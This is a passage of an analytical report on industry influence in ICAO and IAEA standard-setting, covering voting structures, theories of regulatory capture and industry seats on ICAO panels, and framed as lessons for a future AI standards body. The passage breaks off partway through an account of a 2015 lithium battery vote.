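# Industry influence in ICAO and IAEA standard-setting, and what it implies for an AI standards body

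## How ICAO and the IAEA make standards

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are intergovernmental bodies whose members are states. ICAO, a United Nations agency in Montréal, sets the common rules of civil aviation, from pilot licences to accident investigation. The IAEA, in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy, inspects nuclear material to check that nobody diverts it to weapons, and publishes standards for nuclear and radiation safety. Because only governments vote in these bodies, people often call their standards non-commercial, and several proposals for international rules on artificial intelligence (AI) take one or the other as a model. Whether the label "non-commercial" fits depends first on who may propose a rule, who settles its text, and whom it binds.

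### ICAO's members and organs

Fifty-two governments signed the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* in Chicago on 7 December 1944. The treaty, usually called the Chicago Convention, entered into force on 4 April 1947 and created ICAO. ICAO now has 193 member states, which share its regular expenses in proportions they set together.

All ICAO members sit in the Assembly, which meets at least once every three years and gives each state one vote. International organisations can attend as non-voting observers if the Council invites them. The Council governs ICAO between Assemblies, and its member states are elected for three years. According to Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Assembly has elected this new Council for a three-year term*, the Council must include states "of chief importance in air transport", states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and enough others to cover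 every major region. A large aviation sector therefore helps a state qualify for a seat but does not guarantee one. Russia is not among the forty Council states listed in Thome (2026), *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council*.

The Air Navigation Commission is a technical body below the Council, made up of nineteen people with experience in "the science and practice of aeronautics". States nominate them and the Council appoints them for three years, but ICAO describes them as independent experts who act for civil aviation as a whole and represent no state or region. Eight European states share one commissioner, and seven Nordic and Baltic states share another. Russia has its own commissioner, though it has no Council seat.

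### From proposal to Annex

ICAO's rules are called Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs). States are expected to follow standards because safe or efficient international flight needs everyone to apply them in the same way, while recommended practices are desirable but not mandatory. The SARPs are in 19 Annexes to the Chicago Convention, each covering a broad subject. Six sets of more detailed operating procedures, the Procedures for Air Navigation Services (PANS), supplement them. ICAO counts over 12,000 SARPs and constantly revises many of them.

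*Making SARPs*, by the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), which sends experts into the process, describes how ICAO develops a new rule. First, a state, an international organisation or ICAO itself notices a problem. A "job card" then sets out the problem, the steps towards solving it and a timetable, and the Commission must approve the card before work begins. For a complex subject, the Commission turns to a panel of nominated technical experts, who work on the text in meetings and by correspondence until they reach consensus. Simpler matters may go to a smaller study group set up by the Secretariat, ICAO's staff.

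The draft then goes to the Commission for a preliminary review, which normally covers only controversial points. ICAO sends the draft to all member states and to international organisations in a formal State Letter, and they usually have three months to comment. The Secretariat analyses the replies, and the Commission settles the wording in a final review and reports to the Council.

Under Article 90 of the Chicago Convention, the ICAO Council needs a two-thirds vote to adopt a standard. Governments prepare for these votes at a high level. In March 2026, for example, the Council of the European Union adopted *Council Decision (EU) 2026/714* (2026), which set the EU's position for an ICAO Council vote on an amendment to Annex 13, which covers accident investigation. The EU is not a member of ICAO, but all its member states are.

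After an amendment is adopted, states have three months to register disapproval, and those that do not respond are treated as consenting. The amendment takes effect about four months after adoption unless a majority of all member states, currently 97, has objected. It normally applies in practice another four months later, and a state that will not follow it must notify ICAO at least one month before that date. Sources differ on who gives the PANS final approval. IFATCA says the Commission approves them alone, whereas ICAO says the Commission recommends them to the Council.

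ICAO and IFATCA both say a change takes about two years, but they measure different periods. ICAO counts from the first proposal to adoption. IFATCA, in its most specific account, counts from the preliminary review to the day the rule applies, which excludes the panel's earlier work. Either way, a newly proposed rule will rarely apply to aircraft in under two and a half years, although ICAO can speed up urgent items.

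Only governments can adopt a SARP, and each can comment on it first. But the Council votes on a finished proposal, after a panel has drafted it and the Commission has reviewed it twice. Whoever shapes the panel's draft therefore has influence that the Council's voting rules do not reflect.

### What a SARP obliges a state to do

In Article 37 of the Chicago Convention, each state undertakes to collaborate in securing "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in aviation rules. Standards bind states by default. Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard can opt out, but it must notify ICAO of the difference between its own practice and the standard. This is called filing a difference, and ICAO passes the notice on to the other states. For recommended practices, ICAO only invites states to report that they do not follow them.

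Two provisions of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* make it harder for states to opt out of ICAO's standards. Article 12 applies the rules made under the Convention directly over the high seas, where no state has sovereignty. Article 33 requires states to recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences issued by an aircraft's state of registration only if the requirements behind them are "equal to or above the minimum standards" of ICAO. A government that certifies to a lower level therefore gives every other government a reason to turn its aircraft away.

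ICAO does not certify aircraft or license pilots. According to ICAO, its Council may investigate how states carry out the Convention and act as an arbiter, but day to day, other governments impose the sanctions and judge whether an aircraft meets the standard. In making that judgement, they rely heavily on one national regulator's approval of the design.

### What the 2026 Assembly changed

The ICAO Assembly held its 43rd session, an extraordinary one, on 19 and 20 November 2026. It changed the size of the Council but not the rules by which the Council or the Assembly makes decisions.

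In October 2016 states signed two protocols, one to enlarge the Council from 36 states to 40 and the other to enlarge the Air Navigation Commission from 19 members to 21. Each needed 128 ratifications, and ICAO reported that Ecuador deposited the 128th for both on 12 June 2026. The Assembly then had one substantive item, the election of four more Council states. The provisional agenda in ICAO (2026) also included a proposal to suspend several rules of procedure, mainly to shorten the periods for announcing candidates and holding this vote. Ethiopia and Türkiye received 133 votes each, Oman 125 and Indonesia 110, according to figures from Ethiopia's foreign ministry in allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026). The enlarged Council will serve until the next regular election, in 2028.

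Adopting a SARP still takes two thirds of the Council, but the Council has grown from 36 states to 40. Adoption therefore takes 27 votes instead of 24, and blocking a text takes 14 states instead of 13. ICAO still listed nineteen members of the Commission on 1 October 2026, and the Council had yet to appoint the other two.

### The IAEA and its double task

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the United Nations in December 1953. Governments agreed on its founding treaty in New York on 26 October 1956 (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1958), and the Agency began work in 1957. Any state may apply to join. The General Conference, where all members meet every year with one vote each, admits new members on the recommendation of the Board of Governors. Members fund the regular budget, which needs a two-thirds majority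 to pass, and may also make voluntary contributions.

The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors runs the Agency between meetings of the General Conference. Its composition favours civilian nuclear powers more openly than the composition of ICAO's Council favours aviation powers. Under Article VI of the IAEA's published Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten member states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member state in any region not represented among those ten. The General Conference elects the other 22. The Board decides by a simple majority of those voting, except on the budget and a few other questions.

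The IAEA both promotes atomic energy and sets safety standards for it, and these tasks can conflict. Article II of its statute instructs it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", and Article III authorises it to assist research, development and practical application, including the production of electric power. Article III.A.6 also authorises it to establish or adopt safety standards to protect health and minimise danger to life and property. In 1974, the US Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had a similar combination of tasks, so that the promoter of nuclear power would no longer license it, but the IAEA has kept both tasks.

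The IAEA publishes safety standards and also has a treaty duty to help nuclear technology spread, and traces of this pairing appear in the standards programme. The long-term plan for the safety standards that the IAEA (2025) adopted aims at a consistently high level of protection "without unduly limiting the operation of facilities" or innovation. The phrase is weak evidence of a tilt towards industry, because any sensible regulator would want something similar. The people who approve the standards also mostly come from the regulatory side of their governments. Still, the duty to spread the technology is a reason to be careful about assuming that an intergovernmental body is disinterested.

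### Three tiers and an order of approval

The Agency published its first safety standard, on the handling of radioisotopes, in 1958. Delattre (2024), in *Overview of the IAEA Safety Standards*, counted 134 published standards and expected the full set to reach 145. Delattre, who headed the section responsible for them, describes a hierarchy:

- **Safety Fundamentals** state one objective, to protect people and the environment from harmful effects of ionising radiation, and ten principles, among them that somebody must carry responsibility for safety and that facilities need a justification.
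- **Safety Requirements** set out what operators and governments have to do to ensure that protection.
- **Safety Guides** recommend ways of meeting the requirements. An operator may use other measures that achieve the same end.

Before 1995 the Agency prepared standards in different fields by different processes, and some did not fit together. Since then all of them have followed one procedure. The Secretariat first writes a short plan, the document preparation profile, for a new or revised standard, and the relevant safety standards committees review it. National representatives sit on these five committees, which cover nuclear safety, radiation safety, waste, transport and emergency preparedness. The Commission on Safety Standards, a higher committee, then confirms that the proposed standard belongs in the series. Agency staff and outside experts, some of them from industry, write the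 draft, and the committees decide whether it is good enough to send to governments.

Member states then have 120 days to comment, a month longer than ICAO usually allows. The committees check how the drafters have dealt with the comments, editors go through the text, and the Commission on Safety Standards decides whether to endorse it. The Board of Governors then approves Fundamentals and Requirements, while the Director General, who heads the Agency's staff, approves Guides. Governments on the Board therefore never vote on the Guides, which are the most detailed documents and the ones engineers and inspectors are most likely to consult day to day.

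That makes the Commission on Safety Standards important. The IAEA's *Terms of Reference* describe it as a standing body of senior government officials responsible for nuclear regulation at home. States nominate them and pay for their travel, and the Director General chooses among the nominees for four-year terms. The Director General may also invite observers from international organisations and non-governmental bodies. The Commission ordinarily meets twice a year, for up to five working days each time. Governments control Safety Guides through these officials, the committees beneath them and member states' written comments, and that control is limited by the attention they can give to a long technical text.

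### Whom the IAEA's standards bind

Safety standards bind the Agency in its own operations and member states in operations that the Agency assists. They do not otherwise bind a state unless it has agreed to apply them or its own law requires it. A country that builds a research reactor with the Agency's help, for example, must apply the standards to that project. Many states copy the standards, especially the upper two tiers, into national regulations, and the Agency's 2025 plan gives this as a reason for keeping those tiers stable.

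The Agency's inspectors, for whom it is best known, work under safeguards agreements, which are binding treaties about the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. They do not police reactor safety. On safety, the Agency sends review missions, which only advise. Advocates of an "IAEA for AI" often have the inspectors in mind, but the Agency's safety standards are a closer parallel to a technical rulebook for AI models, and they leave enforcement to each state.

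ICAO standards are thus legally stronger than IAEA safety standards. An ICAO standard binds a state unless the state declares a difference, while an IAEA safety standard creates no obligation for a state that does nothing.

### The contrast with ISO

The label "non-commercial" makes most sense in contrast to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which represents the other main way of writing international technical rules. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country. Some are government agencies, as in China, but many are private associations, such as the American National Standards Institute and Germany's DIN. Firms join the national committees that decide a country's position, and send engineers to the international working groups that write the drafts. A company can therefore help write an ISO standard and decide how its country votes on it without any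 ministry taking part. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, and sales of the documents help pay for the system.

Firms have no such route to the final vote at ICAO and the IAEA. Only states vote, through representatives whom their governments choose and can replace, and the texts go to every government for comment beforehand. In that formal sense the two bodies are non-commercial, unlike ISO.

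If a safety standard requires a component to withstand a given load, somebody still has to specify the steel, the weld and the test, and industrial standards bodies do much of that work. The IAEA's 2025 plan calls for continued cooperation with these bodies wherever industrial standards are an effective way to implement its safety standards.

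## What "non-commercial" means, and when influence becomes capture

In the contrast with ISO, "non-commercial" describes who votes. It can also describe who pays, who writes the standards, or whose interests the standards serve, and a body can be non-commercial in one sense but not another. For example, states fund the regular budgets of both ICAO and the IAEA, but engineers from the regulated industries help draft the standards.

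Votes and budgets do not settle whose interest a body's rules serve. A body that governments fund and control can adopt a rule that one manufacturer drafted for its own advantage. A manufacturer can also draft an excellent safety rule, because accidents are bad for its business too. People who recommend ICAO or the IAEA as a model for AI presumably care most about whose interest the rules serve, but facts about votes and money are easier to establish.

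### From government votes to public judgement

To infer from government control that the standards serve the public, one needs an argument with four premises:

1. Only governments decide which standards to adopt.
2. The people who speak for governments are independent of the firms that the standards regulate.
3. Governments can check the technical content of a draft.
4. Governments judge for themselves whether firms comply.

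If all four hold, the standards express public judgement, and commercial judgement enters only as advice that governments are free to reject.

The voting rules largely establish that only governments decide, but a government can vote exactly as its national manufacturer asks, so the independence of its representatives matters too. An independent representative who cannot check a fatigue calculation or a reactor model still has to trust whoever ran it. And a strict rule constrains a manufacturer much less if the manufacturer decides whether its own product complies.

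All four premises can be partly true. If one fails, we lose a reason for confidence in the standard, but that doesn't show the standard favours industry, since a figure that no government checked may still be correct. The conclusion can also be false when every premise seems to hold, because a government may want what the firm wants without any prompting.

### Presence, access and influence

A firm has presence at a standards body when its people attend the meetings, which an attendance list is enough to prove. It has access when it can put its case to those who draft or decide, in the meeting or outside it. Evidence of access includes meeting records, correspondence and interviews with officials. Presence and access are both fairly easy to document, but neither is evidence that the firm changed anything.

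The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where national regulators agree on rules for the world's banks, is a useful comparison because public officials there regulate an industry with deep technical knowledge. Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, used archives and interviews to study lobbying over Basel II, the committee's accord on bank capital. Bank lobbyists had unprecedented access to the process, but Young found that this access did not always give them influence.

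Industry access to policymakers is not improper in itself. In *Corporate Influence in Competition Policymaking*, a background note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Kaur and May (2025) point out that firms supply technical expertise and that some consultations must be confidential because they involve business secrets. They add that lobbying can still distort policy when it is public.

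*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) adopts a definition under which an actor has influence when its preferences help to cause the outcome. By this definition, an airline influenced a standard if the text would have been different had the airline wanted something else. Kaur and May note that this alternative text usually cannot be observed.

### Why a match does not prove influence

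The tempting shortcut is to compare what an industry asked for with what it got. Dür calls this measuring preference attainment, and in one version, which two political scientists applied to fifteen European Commission proposals, the calculation is simple. Let P be the outcome a group wants, A the government's initial position and B its final one. The group's influence is then

|P − A| − |P − B|

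that is, how much closer the government has moved to the group. Suppose airlines want 60 months to fit a new device, and a ministry first proposes 24 and ends at 36. The score is 36 − 24 = 12 months. If the ministry wanted 60 months from the start, the score is zero, although the outcome matches the airlines' wishes perfectly.

Even the score of 12 does not establish a cause. The ministry may have moved because factories could not produce the device any faster, or because another government objected. A score of zero does not rule out influence either. The airlines may have persuaded the ministry before it published any position, or they may have stopped a passenger group from cutting the period to 12 months. Dür calls this second possibility counteractive lobbying, where a group has influence because it prevented something worse.

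Another method, process-tracing, uses documents and interviews to follow the steps from a group's demand to the decision. It tends instead to underestimate influence, because lobbying behind closed doors leaves gaps in the evidence that a strict researcher may read as an absence of influence. Dür also objects to the standard some researchers use to judge influence. One case study judged an oil companies' forum not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions, although the forum had defeated the European oil-pollution fund it opposed. At bodies that deal mainly with technical questions, that standard would exclude most industry influence.

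Researchers can also ask participants who was influential, but the answers are often strategic. In European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists complain of each other's power. Dür recommends combining methods, since preference attainment probably overstates influence and process-tracing understates it. For an ICAO or IAEA standard, the best evidence would be a sequence of drafts with the comments on each. The case for influence would be strong if the text changed after a firm's comment, the committee gave that comment as its reason, and other participants had argued for something else.

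Some firms may get the policies they want without lobbying for them. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) reports a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic. Larger organisations reported more success in influencing policy, even when they lobbied little. The study interprets this as structural power, meaning governments automatically favour economically important interests. However, the survey measured perceived success, and large organisations may also want things that governments would have chosen anyway.

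### When influence becomes capture

Capture is a more serious charge than influence. The OECD's *Preventing Policy Capture* (2017) applies the term to decisions that are "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest towards a specific interest". The think tank InfluenceMap attributes to the OECD a looser wording that requires only that decisions mainly reflect a narrow group's interests. Its report *Corporate Capture and the UN International Civil Aviation Organization* (2025) relies on that wording in finding a strong case of capture in ICAO's climate policy. Under the looser wording, a rule that reflects an industry's interests could count as capture even if it doesn't harm anyone else's.

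The economic theory behind the idea comes from Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry can seek four things from the state: cash, control over the entry of rivals, measures against substitute products, and price-fixing. Stigler thought that industries usually prefer controlling entry to receiving cash, because a subsidy would attract new firms that claim a share of it. He used this to explain American quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers $5 billion a year when $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry equally well.

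Stigler's article made capture theory famous, although Carrigan and Coglianese observe in their chapter on it that it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Its weak point is its generalisation, and an assessment in ProMarket, an online economics publication, identifies the words "as a rule" as an overclaim. Stigler's method is also open to question, because he held that the real purpose of a regulation should be inferred from its effects. Every regulation leaves somebody better off, so finding a beneficiary does not show that the regulation was meant to serve them.

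Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. In their definition, regulation is captured when it is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Someone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

- state what the public interest requires, in terms that evidence or argument could refute;
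- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry deliberately acted to bring about this shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that one might identify the public interest from the statutes a legislature has passed. The nearest equivalents for ICAO and the IAEA are the founding documents. The IAEA's Safety Fundamentals have a single objective, protection against radiation, which gives a fairly clear basis for judging a safety standard. Under Article 44 of the Chicago Convention, ICAO is to meet the world's need for "safe, regular, efficient and economical air transport". A cheaper and slightly less safe rule might serve or undermine that aim, so anyone alleging capture at ICAO has to take a view on how much safety is worth.

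Few cases meet all three requirements. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the US airline market until Congress abolished it, comes closest among American cases. Stigler had noted that the Board had not admitted a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Even there, Carpenter and Moss think it is hard to prove that industry acted deliberately and effectively. They accept that their test may miss some real capture but think false diagnoses are far more common.

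Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of a regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced entirely. Industry may also use its influence to make rules or enforcement less strict, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. This is the more obvious danger for safety standards, but individual cases are harder to detect than a barrier to entry, because the evidence is a requirement missing from the standard.

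### Too much information, and a shared outlook

Because Carpenter and Moss insist on intent, they exclude some ways in which an industry can come to dominate a regulator. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes one. When American agencies make rules, they must consider everything that participants submit, and the law does little to limit the volume. Well-funded participants can therefore send a stream of letters, technical comments and petitions. Agency staff struggle to keep up, and groups with less money drop out because they cannot afford to read the record. The remaining participants can then prevail without having the better argument.

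Wagner calls this information capture, and argues that it can happen even when officials are determined to resist and nobody is trying to manipulate the process. Information capture differs from information dependence, which is a regulator's reliance on data, models or tests that only the regulated firms hold. An agency can have more documents than it can review and still lack a test result it needs.

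Wagner studied American environmental rules, but the same mechanism could operate at ICAO and the IAEA. A country with three nuclear specialists has the same 120 days to comment on a draft IAEA standard as one with three hundred. To show information capture, a researcher would need to establish how much each participant submitted, who stopped commenting as the material grew, and whether the final standard favoured those who remained. The length and complexity of a standard would not be enough to show it, since aircraft and reactors are themselves complicated.

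*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) proposes a subtler mechanism, in which regulators may favour people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks. In one experiment that Kwak cites, participants gave more money to members of their own group, even though the researchers had assigned the groups on trivial grounds. Kwak also recounts that when staff of the new American consumer finance bureau visited a large bank in 2010, a bank executive mistook another regulator for one of the visitors, and the regulator replied, "No, I'm one of you."

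Cultural capture is plausible in aviation and nuclear power, where regulators and manufacturers hire from the same small pool of engineers. But Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture determined a decision. An official who shares an industry's view may have been persuaded by good evidence. Career histories can show that the conditions for cultural capture exist. Better evidence would come from comparing how officials with and without industry backgrounds judged the same draft, though their judgments could also differ because they know different things.

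Neither mechanism necessarily meets Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. They would count a shared outlook as capture only if firms had deliberately cultivated it for their own benefit and the public had suffered. That restriction makes sense when accusing someone of capture, but someone designing an institution has less reason to accept it, because an accidental bias can produce the same bad rule as a deliberate one.

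### Three hard cases

Airlines and passengers both want an aircraft's radio to work with every control tower on its route. Suppose radio manufacturers draft the whole standard, ICAO adopts it unchanged, and the manufacturers profit from it. They had a great deal of influence, but under Carpenter and Moss's test there is no capture, because the standard did not move away from the public interest. A researcher who infers a regulation's purpose from who gains by it might still conclude that the manufacturers had acquired it.

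Industry influence is more worrying if two radio designs work equally well but one depends on a single firm's patents. Passengers would benefit from either, but licence fees could make the patented one more expensive for decades. If the patent owner used its place in the drafting group to defeat the cheaper design, the result would be weak capture, meaning a useful standard that is worse than it needed to be. The shared interest in compatible radios would not justify this, because either design would have made radios compatible.

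An established firm may also want a stricter rule because it hurts rivals. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports economist Sam Peltzman's point that useful safety rules can have this effect. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can. Neither the extra burden on small firms nor large firms' later support for the rule shows that large firms obtained it to hurt rivals. Large American textile firms stopped seeking changes to a limit on cotton dust once they complied with it. One economist saw this as protection against newcomers, but Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support for the limit could explain its survival equally well.

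Stigler's study of truck weight limits suggests a way to separate the motives. By the early 1930s trucks were taking short-haul freight from American railways, and every state limited truck size and weight. Stigler found that limits were looser where the average rail haul was longer and trucks therefore threatened the railways less. For four-wheel trucks, the limit was about 2,900 pounds higher for each extra 100 miles of average haul. But states with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, as a government concerned only about road damage would do.

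The rules in Texas and Louisiana are more telling because protecting the roads cannot explain them. A truck that served only one railway station could carry 14,000 pounds, but a truck that served two or more, and so competed with the railway, could carry only 7,000. The stations a truck serves make no difference to the damage it does to a road. The same test for a stricter aviation or nuclear standard is whether it contains a requirement that disadvantages newcomers and that the safety case does not explain. If it does, the remaining step is to find out who asked for it.

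State ownership is the hardest case for all these definitions. Ethiopia, which won a seat on the enlarged ICAO Council in November 2026, owns Ethiopian Airlines. The French state owns EDF, which operates France's nuclear power stations, and a Russian state corporation, Rosatom, builds and runs Russia's. A government that owns an operator can consider the operator's finances when it instructs its representatives, without any outside firm lobbying it. A researcher looking for industry pressure might then find only a memo from one ministry to another. Kaur and May leave state-owned enterprises outside the scope of their note.

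Even where only governments decide, the representatives of a state that owns a nuclear operator are independent of that operator only if the state separates its roles as owner and regulator. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty, requires this kind of separation for national nuclear regulators, but it does not determine who drafts the instructions for a country's delegation to the IAEA in Vienna.

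A state-owned operator's interests may be public interests within its own country, since its profits can go to the treasury and a national airline can serve public purposes. But an international standard also protects foreign passengers and people who live across the border from a reactor, and they have no share in the profits. To them, the owner's interest is as commercial as a private firm's. State ownership can also help them, since a government can order its own airline to accept costs that private shareholders would resist.

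Selling the operator would not necessarily remove the problem. In the master's thesis *Corporate Power and the Global Climate Regime*, Youriev (2020) used interviews with delegates and data on delegations to compare climate policy at ICAO and at the UN's shipping agency. Youriev concluded that airlines and domestic manufacturers profoundly shape states' positions on aviation's emissions, and that the aviation industry had more influence than shipping mainly because of its close economic ties with states. This single study covers one policy area and does not isolate the effect of ownership. To do that, a researcher could compare comments on the same draft standard from states that own their operators and states that do not, while allowing for the size and age of their fleets or reactors.

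## Industry seats and votes in ICAO's technical bodies

Only states vote in ICAO's Council, the last stage of standard-setting. But industry associations nominate some members of the panels that draft the standards, and those members vote alongside the ones governments nominate. How much this matters depends on how often panel votes are close and how freely the Air Navigation Commission and the Council depart from a panel's advice.

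### Who may attend

ICAO publishes a list of organisations that it may invite to "suitable" meetings. Besides United Nations bodies and other intergovernmental organisations, it contains 60 non-governmental ones. Some are learned societies, such as the International Geographic Union. Many represent businesses, such as airlines, airports, manufacturers, freight forwarders, aircraft brokers and insurers. The list also includes federations of pilots, controllers, dispatchers, transport workers and the families of air crash victims, but no general consumer organisation for passengers. Listed organisations are not guaranteed a seat at any particular meeting.

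ICAO notes that it does not officially classify these organisations as "observers". Almost everyone uses the word, including ICAO, whose page on the *Air Navigation Commission* mentions people from states and industry who take part "as observers". The choice of word matters little at the Council and the Commission, where outside organisations have no vote. But "observer" can mislead on a panel, because an organisation on the list may nominate a full member.

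### The eight organisations at the Air Navigation Commission

The Commission's nineteen members do not meet alone. IFATCA's *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels* names eight international organisations that take part in its meetings without being members:

| Organisation | Whom it represents |
|---|---|
| Airports Council International (ACI) | Airport operators, many of them publicly owned |
| Civil Air Navigation Services Organisation (CANSO) | Providers of air traffic control, many of them state-owned |
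| International Air Transport Association (IATA) | Airlines |
| International Business Aviation Council (IBAC) | Operators of business aircraft |
| International Coordinating Council of Aerospace Industries Associations (ICCAIA) | Aircraft and engine manufacturers |
| International Council of Aircraft Owner and Pilot Associations (IAOPA) | Private owners and pilots of small aircraft |
| International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) | Airline pilots |
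| International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) | Air traffic controllers |

IFATCA describes all eight as coming from industry, but they represent different interests. ACI, CANSO, IATA, IBAC and ICCAIA represent organisations that build or run something and would have to pay for a stricter rule. IFALPA and IFATCA represent staff, who work under the rules and sometimes oppose their employers. IAOPA fits neither group well because its members are mostly individuals who fly their own aircraft and pay their own costs. Anyone counting industry seats at ICAO should therefore say whether they include the staff federations and IAOPA, since the count here falls from eight to five without them.

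The Commission normally holds three nine-week sessions a year, each including a three-week recess. The eight can speak at both of its reviews of a draft. Most governments have no comparable access. Thirty-two states jointly or separately nominated the commissioners serving in October 2026, and several others send observers, so well over half of ICAO's 193 members have neither a nominee nor an observer present. Those states can still comment in writing, but they can't follow the whole discussion as an airline association can.

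CANSO's *ICAO Affairs*, a leaflet for its member companies and agencies, invites them to join ICAO panels and working groups and tells them that taking part "enables you to influence key decisions". CANSO also keeps a team in Montréal and works with other industry bodies to "agree common positions". The leaflet is recruitment material, and an association has every reason to make panel work sound important, so it is decent evidence of what CANSO hopes to achieve but only weak evidence that it succeeds.

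### The rules for panels

ICAO's *ANC Technical Panels* lists nineteen panels under the Air Navigation Commission, covering subjects such as airworthiness, flight operations, radio frequencies and dangerous goods. Each panel elects its chair from its own members and has a secretary from ICAO's staff. The rules for all of them are in ICAO's *Directives for Panels of the Air Navigation Commission* (Doc 7984, 2024).

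The Council approved the current text in November 2023. It replaced an edition of 2014, which set out the following arrangement:

- States and international organisations nominate members, and a panel normally has 15 to 20 of them.
- Members serve in a "personal, expert capacity" and do not represent whoever nominated them.
- The nominating state or organisation bears its member's expenses.
- A panel tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, a recommendation needs the support of a "clear majority".
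- Members whom international organisations nominate vote like any other member. Observers may speak but do not vote.

The foreword to the 2024 edition still treats international organisations as nominators, and practice since then is consistent with this. In January 2025 the Dangerous Goods Panel (DGP), which writes ICAO's rules for carrying hazardous cargo, had 25 members. States had nominated 22 of them, and IATA, IFALPA and ICCAIA had nominated one each. Denmark, Finland, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland had only observers on the panel, so they could not vote on dangerous goods rules, although IATA, which represents airlines, and ICCAIA, which represents manufacturers, could.

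Panels have also outgrown the size set in 2014. According to VAI's *ICAO Flight Ops Panel considers working papers on standards, practices* (2025), the Flight Operations Panel has more than 30 members, including VAI, the trade association for helicopters and other vertical-lift aircraft. A larger panel reduces industry's share of the votes if the extra members come from governments and increases it if they come from associations.

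The "personal, expert capacity" rule is the main safeguard against voting on instructions. Members are supposed to judge the evidence as an engineer or inspector would, whatever their employer prefers. But ICCAIA's member of the Dangerous Goods Panel in 2025 was a Boeing specialist in aircraft fire protection, and the Global Express Association's observer worked for the parcel carrier UPS. Such employees know the subject better than almost anyone else, and they return to the same employer after the meeting. In its leaflet, CANSO asks volunteers to share their views "on behalf of the wider membership", which is hard to reconcile with a personal capacity. The foreword to the Directives even offers states and organisations help in "instructing" members in their duties. Government inspectors face similar pressure from their ministries. The rule may well affect how members argue, since a member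 who appeals to a company's costs is openly breaking it, but no outsider can check whether it affects how they vote.

The rule on expenses can also make it harder for small states to take part. A large manufacturer can easily pay for an engineer to travel to Montréal, whereas a small aviation authority may have one dangerous goods inspector and no travel budget. Only two of the 22 state nominees on the 2025 panel came from Africa. Cost may be one reason, and a shortage of specialists may be another.

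### How four votes work on a panel of eighteen

On a hypothetical panel of 18 members, states nominate 14 and industry associations nominate 4, from airlines, manufacturers, airports and business aviation. All 18 vote, so a simple majority is 10. "Clear majority" has no fixed threshold, so a chair could reasonably want more, perhaps two thirds, which would be 12.

| State nominees (for–against) | Industry nominees | Whole panel | What the industry votes change |
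|---|---|---|---|
| 6–8 | All four for | 10–8 | A proposal that most state nominees oppose gets a majority |
| 8–6 | All four against | 8–10 | A proposal that most state nominees support fails |
| 10–4 | All four against | 10–8 | A comfortable margin becomes a narrow one |
| 12–2 | All four against | 12–6 | Nothing, even if the chair wants two thirds |
| 8–6 | Two for, two against | 10–8 | Nothing |

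Under a simple majority, the four industry members voting together can carry a proposal with the support of only six of the fourteen state nominees. They can also block a proposal that as many as nine state nominees support, because the vote is then tied at 9–9. If ten state nominees are in favour, the four cannot outvote them, but a 10–8 result is hard to call a clear majority, and the panel may well delay the proposal by continuing to work on the text. If the chair insists on two thirds, the four need only three state nominees to block any proposal.

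The industry votes cancel out when the associations disagree, as they often do, and matter less on a larger panel. On the 2025 Dangerous Goods Panel, IATA and ICCAIA each had one vote among 25 members, so they could change the result only if the 22 state nominees were almost evenly divided.

ICAO's technical bodies rarely vote. Members seek consensus by changing the wording until nobody objects strongly enough to hold up the text, and a single well-prepared member can gain a good deal in the process. An analysis of votes would miss this influence.

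The panel's result is only a recommendation. The Commission can rewrite or reject it, and governments can still oppose it in the consultation and the Council. Industry has no vote at any of these later stages. A proposal that won 10–8 in the panel, with industry support and against most state nominees, would still need to get past the governments that nominated those opponents, so a purely commercial rule would be difficult to get adopted.

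A proposal that a panel rejects does not go through these checks. No draft goes out in a State Letter, so most governments may never hear of the proposal. The Commission and the Council can still act, but someone with enough influence has to raise the matter again. Industry votes on panels are therefore better suited to preventing rules than to making them, and a proposal blocked before consultation leaves little evidence.

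### The lithium battery vote of 2015

One panel vote, in which 18 votes were cast, became public. Rechargeable lithium-ion batteries can overheat and ignite others nearby. US government tests found that a small number of them could cause an explosion that would let the fire-suppressing gas escape from an airliner's cargo hold. In 2015 ICCAIA and IFALPA jointly asked the Dangerous Goods Panel to prohibit dense shipments of these batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft until there was a safer way to carry them.

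On 28 October 2015 the panel rejected a ban by 11 votes to 7. The ballot was secret, but officials described it to the Associated Press, whose report appeared in Claims Journal's *UN Panel Rejects Rechargable Battery Ban on Air Shipments Despite Fire Risk* (2015):

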